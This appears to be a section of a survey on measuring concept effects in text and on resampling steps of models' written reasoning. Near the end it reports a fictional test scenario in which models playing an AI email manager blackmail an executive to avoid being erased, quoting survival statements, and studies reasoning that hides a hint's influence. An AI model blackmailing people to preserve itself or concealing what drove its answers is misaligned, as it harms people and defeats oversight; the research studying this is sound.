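A word swap tests a concept in only one wording. The methods in this section try to estimate the effect of the concept itself, such as a patient's gender or the quality of a restaurant's service, however the text expresses it. Because a concept can be worded in many ways, changing it is what epidemiologists call a compound treatment. Abstract counterfactuals also deal with meanings, but they condition on the meaning of an output, whereas these methods estimate the effect of a concept in the input.

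### Individual and average effects

Let $x_i$ be a text that expresses a concept with the value $c$, and let $x_i'$ be the text its author would have written if the value had been $c'$ and everything else had been the same. If $f$ is the model's output, such as a predicted star rating, the individual effect of the concept on text $i$ and the average effect over $n$ texts are

$$\Delta_i = f(x_i') - f(x_i), \qquad \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

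Suppose a model predicts these ratings for three restaurant reviews, each in a version with rude service and a version with friendly service.

| Review | Rude service | Friendly service | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent food | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| average food | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| terrible food | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The average effect is 0.8 stars. In practice, only one version of each review exists. If the first two diners had friendly service and the third had rude service, the friendly reviews average 4.05 stars and the rude one gets 1.3. The difference of 2.75 stars is more than three times the real effect, because the diners who had good service also had good food.

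In this kind of counterfactual, the background noise is everything about the diner and the meal that shaped the review, rather than a sampler's random numbers. Nobody recorded it, so researchers can only approximate the counterfactual review.

Researchers can also use concept effects to check a model's explanations of its own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines these explanations as faithful to the extent that they mention concepts in line with the concepts' measured effects on the answers.

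### Reviews edited by people

The most direct approximation is to ask someone to edit the text. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to make a review's description of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent, and to leave everything else alone. Including the edited versions, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect of every text, and five rated the text as a whole from one to five stars.

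The ratings show how much each aspect matters to human readers. Abraham and colleagues compared this with how much each aspect affected a version of BERT that they had trained to predict the ratings.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Effect on readers' rating | Effect on BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

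The researchers consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but BERT reacted to service almost half as strongly again as readers did.

An average effect also depends on which reviews go into it. Removing negative comments about food raised readers' ratings by 1.37 stars on average, and adding positive comments where there were none raised them by 1.02. For any one review, these two steps must add up to the full change from negative to positive. The two averages add up to 2.39, instead of the 1.84 average for the full change, because they cover different pairs of texts.

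In 99% of cases, a majority of the labellers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. This check covers the four aspects but not tone, length or style, which could also change. Many edits were large. The edit distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, where 0 means no change. Abraham and colleagues did not compare the edits with paraphrases of similar size, so the measured effects are partly due to rewording.

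They used the edited reviews to test methods that estimate concept effects without seeing the edits. A simple baseline did best. To estimate the effect of better service, it picks a different real review with better service and otherwise the same aspect labels, then takes the difference between the model's outputs on the two reviews. Most of the more elaborate methods did worse, although some of them lacked information the baseline had, such as which value the concept was changing to.

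### Edits written by a language model

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write the edits. The prompt named the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed.

Choosing what to hold fixed requires a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which. In one example, a patient tells an online doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and a classifier suggests a disease. One disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so the loss of taste is a confounder, a concept correlated with the cough but not caused by it. An edit that removes the cough should keep the loss of taste. The sore throat may result from the cough, which makes it a mediator. To estimate the cough's total effect, the rewriter should let the sore throat change too, but to estimate the direct effect,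 it should keep the sore throat fixed.

Gat and colleagues scored each method by how far its estimates were from the effects calculated with CEBaB's human edits, averaging three measures of distance. They used the methods to explain three small classifiers and two versions of Llama 2, from 2023.

| Method | Error with one counterfactual | Error averaging ten |
|---|---|---|
| small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
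| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| random review with the desired label | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Matching, like the baseline in CEBaB, uses an existing text instead of writing a new one. For "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a match with good service might be "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". Gat and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that turns texts into vectors, to place each review near ChatGPT's edits of it and near reviews that share its other aspects, but away from texts in which the wrong aspect had changed. Matching can be up to a thousand times faster than generating an edit, but the matched texts usually describe different restaurants, and any difference the labels don't cover can affect the estimate.

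Edits written by a language model can also change more than the intended concept. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* reports that language models write fluent edits but struggle to keep the changes minimal. That study's edits aimed to flip a classifier's label rather than change a given concept, but either kind of edit can be larger than necessary.

The score against CEBaB may not drop much when ChatGPT's edits also make a review more polished. If people do the same when they edit, the shared change counts as agreement. Gat and colleagues found that the methods ranked in the same order on a second dataset, about opinions in tweets, but GPT-4 had written the reference edits for that dataset.

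### Making a model forget a concept

Before language models could edit text this well, researchers tried to change the concept inside the model. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that judges the sentiment of news articles. An article about a controversial politician contains harsh adjectives, so a correlation can't show whether the classifier reacts to the politician or to the adjectives. Deleting the politician's name is not enough, because the rest of the article probably still reveals who it is about.

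Their method trains a copy of BERT to represent texts without the concept. It sets BERT against a component that tries to recover the concept from BERT's internal representation, and it rewards BERT for making this impossible. BERT must meanwhile keep the information about control concepts, which are other concepts that go with the first one and should stay. A new classifier then learns the original task from the altered representation. The estimated effect for text $x$ is

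$$f'(\phi'(x)) - f(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ and $f$ are the original representation and classifier, and $\phi'$ and $f'$ are the new ones.

The text stays the same, so no rewriter can add its own style. But the training may make the new classifier differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the concept, and it may also remove any correlated concept that nobody listed as a control. The method can only remove a concept, so it can estimate what happens when a review doesn't mention service but not what happens when the service improves.

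Feder and colleagues built four datasets to test CausaLM, three of which include counterfactual texts. On CEBaB, CausaLM did not beat a baseline that uses another review in place of the counterfactual, though CausaLM had less information.

### Turning an internal change back into text

A change to a vector gives a researcher nothing to read. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, therefore convert the changed vector back into a text. They applied this to gender in Bias in Bios, with biographies of up to 64 tokens:

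1. An encoder called GTR-base turns the biography into a single vector.
2. An intervention changes the gender information in the vector.
3. An inverter, a language model trained to reconstruct texts from their vectors, writes a first guess at a text that matches the changed vector.
4. The encoder turns the guess into a vector. A second language model receives the difference between this vector and the target, and revises the guess. This step repeats until the vectors are close enough or a limit is reached.

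The three interventions compared were LEACE, MiMiC and MiMiC+. LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than by always guessing the more common gender. MiMiC is the method Ravfogel and colleagues used to steer gender, and MiMiC+ pushes the vectors further in the same direction.

Human readers confirmed that MiMiC changed the gender in most texts. After a change from male to female, they judged 86% of the biographies to be about a woman, compared with 10% before. After a change from female to male, they judged 82% to be about a man, up from 3%.

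After LEACE removed the gender information, readers took 66% of the women's biographies to be about men and found the gender unclear in only 8%. A short biography can hardly avoid pronouns, so the inverter apparently had to use gendered ones even when the vector no longer indicated a gender.

The new texts also show what else is correlated with gender in the encoder. When biographies of doctors changed from male to female, "Dr." often became "Ms". When biographies changed from female to male, words like "developer" and "managers" became more common. In one example, the original describes a Florida lawyer who handles a variety of legal issues, and the MiMiC+ version describes a woman who practises family law, including child custody.

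Some of these changes, such as moving the lawyer's award from 2017 to 2016, have nothing to do with gender. The inverter alters dates, numbers and places even when the vector is unchanged. It also loses some of the information about a person's work. A classifier trained on biographies reconstructed without changing gender recognised professions with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals.

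Avitan and colleagues compared word frequencies in the changed texts with those in texts reconstructed from unchanged vectors, to separate the inverter's errors from the effect of the intervention. Both sets had gone through the inverter, so most of its usual errors should appear in both.

This comparison can't remove errors in the direction of the change itself. Suppose 60% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% of the men are. The difference between the average vectors of women and men then contains a gender part plus 0.4 times the difference between nurses and other professions. Adding it to a man's vector changes the gender represented and also moves the vector part of the way towards nursing. Calculating the difference within one profession, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with professors, avoids this problem but leaves subtler differences between the groups, such as their fields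 of research.

A shift towards family law is a finding for someone studying the encoder's stereotypes. But it makes the comparison invalid for someone who wants to know how a hiring model would treat the same lawyer if the lawyer were a woman, because the specialism has changed too.

Avitan and colleagues also used the texts as extra training data for a profession classifier, to make it rely less on gender. For each profession, they measured the gap between how often the classifier recognised it for men and for women, then averaged the gaps.

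| Training data | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| original biographies | 14.3 |
| originals plus LEACE texts | 13.0 |
| originals plus MiMiC texts | 12.1 |
| biographies without pronouns and other gender markers | 11.2 |
| originals plus MiMiC+ texts | 10.6 |

They write that adding the new texts works better than removing gender markers, but this is true only of the MiMiC+ texts, which are also the most stereotyped of the three.

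### Rewriting the rewrite

Comparing two texts that have been through the same process also works for ordinary rewriting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for reward models, which score a language model's responses and so steer its training. It aims to estimate how much attributes such as length or helpfulness affect a reward model's scores.

Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, but it also corrected typos almost every time. If the original had typos, comparing it with the rewrite would also measure the effect of better spelling on the reward. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the original attribute, and compared the two rewritten texts.

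They tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to those that started with one. The table shows the rewards for two reviews, the first with typos.

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| with typos | vowel, −7.6 | consonant, −5.6 | vowel, −5.6 |
| without typos | consonant, −5.2 | vowel, −5.2 | consonant, −5.1 |

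The effect of starting with a vowel is the reward for the vowel version minus the reward for the consonant version. With a single rewrite, the first review gives

$$-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0,$$

so an initial vowel seems to cost two points. With two rewrites, it gives

$$-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0.$$

For the second review, the single rewrite gives 0 and the double rewrite gives −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1. The average over the two reviews is −1.0 for the single rewrite and −0.05 for the double rewrite.

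The general argument splits the reward into a part $a$ that depends on the attribute and a part $b$ that depends on features the rewriter may alter, such as spelling. Let $\xi$ stand for these features in the original, and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ for the same features after one and two rewrites. If the original has the attribute, the two estimates are

$$\text{one rewrite:}\quad a(1) - a(0) + b(\xi) - b(\xi_1),$$
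$$\text{two rewrites:}\quad a(1) - a(0) + b(\xi_2) - b(\xi_1).$$

In the second line, the last two terms cancel on average if the rewriter's side effects have the same distribution both times. An individual estimate can still be wrong, so the method is more reliable for average effects.

One of the two assumptions behind the cancellation is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This would fail if GPT-4o added a friendly greeting whenever it made a response more helpful but never when it made one less helpful. The greeting would then appear in only one of the two texts, and its effect would count as part of the effect of helpfulness. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions partly determine what "helpful" means.

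The other assumption is that the reward is the sum of its two parts. If the reward model penalised typos more in positive reviews than in negative ones, the effect of sentiment would depend on spelling. Double rewriting would then measure the effect in text without typos, which may differ from the effect in the original reviews.

Side effects can also build up. If each rewrite shortens a text by 10%, a 100-word response has 90 words after the first rewrite and 81 after the second. The shorter rewrite has the attribute if the original response did and lacks it otherwise. As long as the reward is additive, the resulting errors have opposite signs for the two kinds of response and largely cancel out in a dataset with equal numbers of each.

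In the full vowel experiment, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly negative. They also measured how much length affects a sentiment classifier, an effect that should be close to zero. They selected reviews so that longer ones were more often positive, which greatly changed the simple difference between long and short reviews. The estimates from a single rewrite were small but became more negative, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

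The true effect was about zero in both tests, so they show that the method avoids false alarms but not that it recovers the size of a real effect. On several leading reward models, it found smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger effects of sentiment, than a simple comparison of responses with and without each attribute. One of these models was designed to correct another's preference for long responses, and the new estimates suggest that it was a smaller improvement than it had seemed.

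Unlike the paraphrase baseline of Yang and colleagues, which matches the number of changed tokens, double rewriting matches the changes the rewriter tends to make and keeps the sign of the difference.

### Testing the methods against known effects

A test with real effects of known size requires control over how the texts are generated. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) wrote structural causal models for three kinds of text: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. Equations with random noise determine the values of concepts such as age, education and race. GPT-4o then uses these values, a template and the background of an invented author to write a text of around 300 words.

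To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, keep all the noise the same, and recalculate the concepts that depend on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes the text again with the same template and author. They set the temperature to zero, so there is no sampling noise to replay.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models, all from 2024 or earlier. They measured the error much as Gat and colleagues had. They also checked how often each method correctly predicted which of two changes would raise an answer's probability more. Random guessing should be right about half the time.

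| Method | Error | Correct order | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

This reverses the result on CEBaB, where model-written edits had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that the edits did well on CEBaB because people had written its reference texts by the same kind of editing. In their own data, changing one concept can change several others, and a rewriter that edits only the obvious sentences misses those further changes. They could test LEACE only on the symptom posts and on open models. Its error was 0.65, about the same as that of model-written edits on those posts.

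Matching's advantage over editing depends partly on this setup. DeBERTa, a small classifier, was trained on the same task and the same kind of data as the matching encoder, so the two probably rely on similar features. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, matching was only slightly more accurate than editing.

The known effects are exact for the process that Toker and colleagues defined, but that process includes GPT-4o's writing. When one concept changes, GPT-4o may also phrase unrelated sentences differently, and the "true" effect includes any change this causes in the explained model's output. Measuring this part would require a comparison text that expresses the same concepts in other words.

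The same applies to their finding that Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o react little to race, gender and age, which they attribute to training against bias. GPT-4o's predictions about job applicants changed less than most other models' predictions. But in the workplace violence data, race affected GPT-4o more than any other model. In the applicant data, gender influences an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. A model that ignored gender but valued education would therefore still show an effect of gender.

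Double rewriting was not among the eight methods. It has yet to be tested on texts where the true effect is known and not zero, and LIBERTy's texts would make that possible. A second rewrite can cancel errors caused by the rewriter's style but not those caused by missed changes in related concepts, so the comparison would also show how much each contributes to the error of model-written edits.

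## Testing steps of written reasoning by resampling

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model processes this text as it generates the rest, so a step can affect the answer just as a word in the prompt can. Reading the steps is a poor way to tell which ones affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar sentences from one attempt at a geometry problem. One raises the possibility that the problem was set up wrongly, and the other that a point called A was misplaced. The sentence about the setup left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged. The one about point A led to the discovery of a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

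### Editing the reasoning

The earliest tests edited the model's written reasoning directly. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the original text.

A researcher can also cut the reasoning after every sentence and make the model answer immediately. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this 100 times per sentence with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Sentences containing calculations changed the forced answers most. But if a model chooses the right formula in its third sentence and works out the result in its last, its forced answers will be wrong until the end. This test would then attribute the correct answer entirely to the calculation, even though the calculation was bound to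 follow once the model had chosen the formula.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace parts of the reasoning with padding and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls. In solutions to school maths problems, chains of equations were 11 times as common among the most important parts as among those with little effect. Padding makes the text unnatural, as it does in prompts, but the scores seem to contain some real information. Training three small models to learn more from the important parts raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points compared with treating all parts equally. With three runs per model, the gain in final accuracy was statistically significant for only one model.

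Mistakes inserted into a model's reasoning often have little effect on its final answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve. One problem was to find a two-digit number with a certain property. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation. When they inserted a Wikipedia passage about slavery, it wrote that the problem was about a two-digit number and continued solving it. For most models and edits, a majority of the eight continuations still reached the correct answer on nearly every problem.

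This doesn't show that the models' own steps are unimportant, because an inserted mistake is easy to detect when it doesn't fit the surrounding text, and a model that can solve the problem anyway can correct it.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it should be harmless. It also made the reasoning sound more confident, with 7.6% of sentences expressing doubt after a paraphrase, compared with 15.3% in normal reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that models correct themselves less when their reasoning expresses less doubt. However, they paraphrased all the reasoning up to the chosen point, whereas their other edits changed only one step, so the amount of rewritten text could explain part of the difference.

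### Letting the model write the replacement

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. A handwritten sentence is usually off-policy.

After the same preceding text, a sentence has the same effect whether the model sampled it or a researcher inserted it, because the network has no record of who wrote it. A researcher can insert a handwritten sentence such as "But is that ethical?" almost anywhere, but if the model would almost never write it at that point, its effect there reveals little about the model's usual reasoning.

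Resampling avoids this by letting the model write the replacement. Bogdan and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence under test. Generate 100 continuations and count the final answers.
2. Cut the reasoning just before that sentence and generate another 100 continuations. Each begins with a new sentence in its place.
3. Convert the original sentence and each replacement into vectors, and discard the continuations whose replacement is too similar to the original.
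4. Compare the answers in the remaining continuations with those from step 1.

This is interventional generation, so it gives the sentence's average effect in this context.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits of four bits each would give 20, but the first bit is a zero, so the answer is 19. Suppose a model's reasoning includes the sentence "Let me check this by converting to decimal", and resampling gives these invented counts.

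| Continuations | Number | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| sentence cut, replacement means the same | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| sentence cut, replacement means something else | 40 | 12 | 28 |

With the sentence, 80% of the answers are correct. Without it, 60% are correct, but most of the continuations sampled without it begin by proposing the same check in other words. Of the 40 that begin differently, only 30% reach the correct answer, so deciding to check raises accuracy by 50 percentage points.

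Bogdan and colleagues express the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the distribution of answers with the sentence and $p'$ the distribution without it, the divergence is

$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a)\,\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Using natural logarithms, the measure is 0.58 for the 40 continuations and 0.10 for all 100. It doesn't show whether the sentence made the correct answer more or less likely. Du and colleagues object that it can also grow when probability only moves between irrelevant answers. They instead use the difference in the chance of a given answer, keeping all the continuations, and call this the sentence's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning.

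The two approaches are closely related. Let $r$ be the probability that the model would write an equivalent sentence anyway, $Q$ the chance of the answer with that sentence, and $Q'$ its chance with a different one. If equivalent sentences have the same effect, then

$$\text{advantage} = Q - [\,rQ + (1-r)Q'\,] = (1-r)(Q - Q').$$

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A step the model always writes has an advantage of zero, however much the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues accept this consequence. A strong model may need a certain intermediate result to evaluate a logical expression, but if it always works that result out, the step does not change the expected outcome.

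Discarding similar replacements removes the factor $1-r$ but leaves less data. If 95 of the 100 replacements in the example had meant the same as the original step, the estimate of 30% would come from five continuations and have a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

The result also depends on how one measures similarity. Bogdan and colleagues count two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs in their data, so half of all pairs count as different by definition. Sentences with opposite meanings can have similar vectors if they share most of their words. If the measure treats "the leading zero counts" and "the leading zero does not count" as equivalent, it discards the replacements that would have shown the sentence's importance.

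### Single tokens that redirect an answer

Resampling also works for individual tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in an answer, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from it.

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely final answer until the model wrote "Mia" as the start of "Mia Sara". After that, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, although she was born in a different year. In a maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by" after "weekly consumption". One led to 3,528 dollars and the other to 504, but the correct answer was 21.

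A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 27% to 43% of answers to the maths and knowledge questions, but in none of the answers to simple questions about coin flips. Some changes may be partly due to noise. With 30 continuations, an answer's estimated probability can have a standard error of nine percentage points. The calculation also weighted each continuation by its probability, although likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. A 100-token continuation whose tokens are on average 5% more probable than those of another counts about 130 times as much, so a few continuations can dominate the estimate.

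*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) examined the noise using two open 8-billion-parameter models, one from 2024 and one from 2025. With up to 1,000 continuations per token, most small jumps disappeared and a few sharp ones remained. So some tokens do redirect the answer, but many apparent changes in a small sample come from chance.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens on average. With 100 continuations per sentence, each about as long as the rest of the trace, resampling a single trace takes about 30 million tokens. Bigelow and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by smoothing, which combines results from neighbouring positions between sharp changes. On Llama 3 8B, smoothing with 30 continuations per token was as accurate as using seven times as many without it. But it made the estimates slightly worse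 at the largest changes, which researchers most want to find.

Having another model read the reasoning and pick out the important steps would take less computation. Du and colleagues tested this on maths solutions by a small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off. They used 50 continuations per step and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified. Qwen3.6-27B, the best of the models used without further training, ranked the steps better than chance, but its score was only a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Specially trained models reached about half of that maximum for wrong solutions and at most a fifth for correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions may be easier because the decisive step is often the final line, where the small model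 makes up an answer.

### Plans, calculations and early decisions

Bogdan and colleagues resampled 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten maths problems that their model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Sentences that made a plan, expressed uncertainty or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations. Calculations had mattered most when the researchers forced the model to answer early. Both findings can be correct, because the plan determines whether the model performs the calculation that supplies the number it needs.

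They also compared resampling with a test inside the network that blocked later text from drawing directly on a given sentence. The two methods' estimates of how strongly sentences affected one another were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. The correlation was low partly because of noise and partly because resampling measures a sentence's total effect, whereas the internal test tries to measure its direct effect.

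Many later steps do not affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each answer after every step and found that models often go from shifting guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

Du and colleagues make the stronger claim that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". In their experiments, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61% when Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode. But they measured the chance of a correct answer by letting the model finish its reasoning, so a high chance at the first step may only mean that the model reliably solves the problem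 as it reasons. Forcing the model to answer immediately would show which problems it had already solved.

These resampling experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier. The results of Du and colleagues also suggest that the method finds less as models improve, because few steps change the outcome when a model nearly always solves the problem. Testing a newer model this way would require problems at the edge of its ability and access to its full reasoning, so that researchers could restart the reasoning from the middle.

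### Handwritten and resampled sentences compared

Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in a fictional blackmail scenario. A model plays Alex, an AI system that manages a company's email. Alex learns that an executive called Kyle will erase it at five o'clock, and that he is having an affair. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some of these sentences by hand, took others from different traces and generated the rest by resampling at the point of the edit.

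Handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed how often the models blackmailed Kyle. Resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The difference was less clear in the text immediately after the inserted sentence.

| | Handwritten: ignored | Handwritten: plan changed | Resampled: ignored | Resampled: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 64.7% | 11.4% | 67.4% |
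| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 78.5% | 7.1% | 87.4% |
| Maths problems | 9.2% | 64.7% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

On maths problems, the models ignored resampled sentences more than three times as often as handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context.

Resampled sentences may also be more effective because they are more specific. After a plan to get Kyle's passcode through another person, the model wrote "However, that's speculative", an objection to that plan. A typical handwritten sentence was the more general "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One could test whether specificity explains the difference by writing equally specific objections by hand.

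### Steps that come back

Replacing a sentence does not remove its idea if the model expresses the idea again later. Reasoning also often repeats information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single important step revealed little, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. If a trace states a result twice, replacing the second statement leaves the first. If the first is replaced instead, the model may work out the result again. Each statement then seems unimportant, although the model may need at least one of them to reach the answer.

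Macar and colleagues therefore check each new continuation for the idea. If it reappears, they cut the text there and resample, counting how many rounds it takes before the idea stops reappearing. They then calculate the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

The researchers applied this method to 20 blackmail traces from each of four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them had almost no effect on blackmail, while removing plans had a larger effect. Before the researchers excluded continuations in which the idea returned, all types of sentence had seemed about equally important.

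The result for plans is partly a product of the method, because a model rarely blackmails someone without first writing that it will. Suppose 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail, all 60 state a plan to threaten Kyle, and 10 of the other 40 consider the plan but reject it. Keeping only the continuations that never mention the plan leaves 30, none of which end in blackmail. The plan would appear decisive even if replacing the original sentence had changed nothing.

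The result for survival is more informative because blackmail doesn't require a statement about survival. But it shows only that the statement had little effect. The threat of being erased may still have had an effect, because the emails about it stay in the prompt throughout and can influence the model even if it never mentions survival. Testing the threat itself would require removing it from the emails. Macar and colleagues also caution that they studied the text and not the model's internal representations.

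### Whether influential sentences are true

A sentence can affect the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. Macar and colleagues studied this using multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a reasoning trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint and gave the same model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the question with the first part of that trace already written.

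The more of the reasoning the researchers included, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint biases many small choices, such as which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

However, including more of any reasoning that ends in B should make B more likely, whether or not a hint influenced that reasoning. A better comparison would use traces that reached B without a hint. If including more of those traces raised the share of B in the same way, the gradual increase would be a general feature of reasoning towards an answer.

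In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job. Macar and colleagues report that remarks that a candidate was overqualified were among those that most increased the chance of rejection. For one CV, "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the chance of an interview by 2.7 percentage points. But for four of the eight CVs, "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points. These effects are small and may be partly noise. A negative remark can also help a candidate if the model would otherwise have written something worse.

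The model's decisions also differed between applicants with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of white men, although such reasoning almost never mentions race or sex. In a statistical model, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5% of this gap on average. Some of these sentences may only have reflected a decision the model was already likely to make. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, yet resampling showed it had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer.
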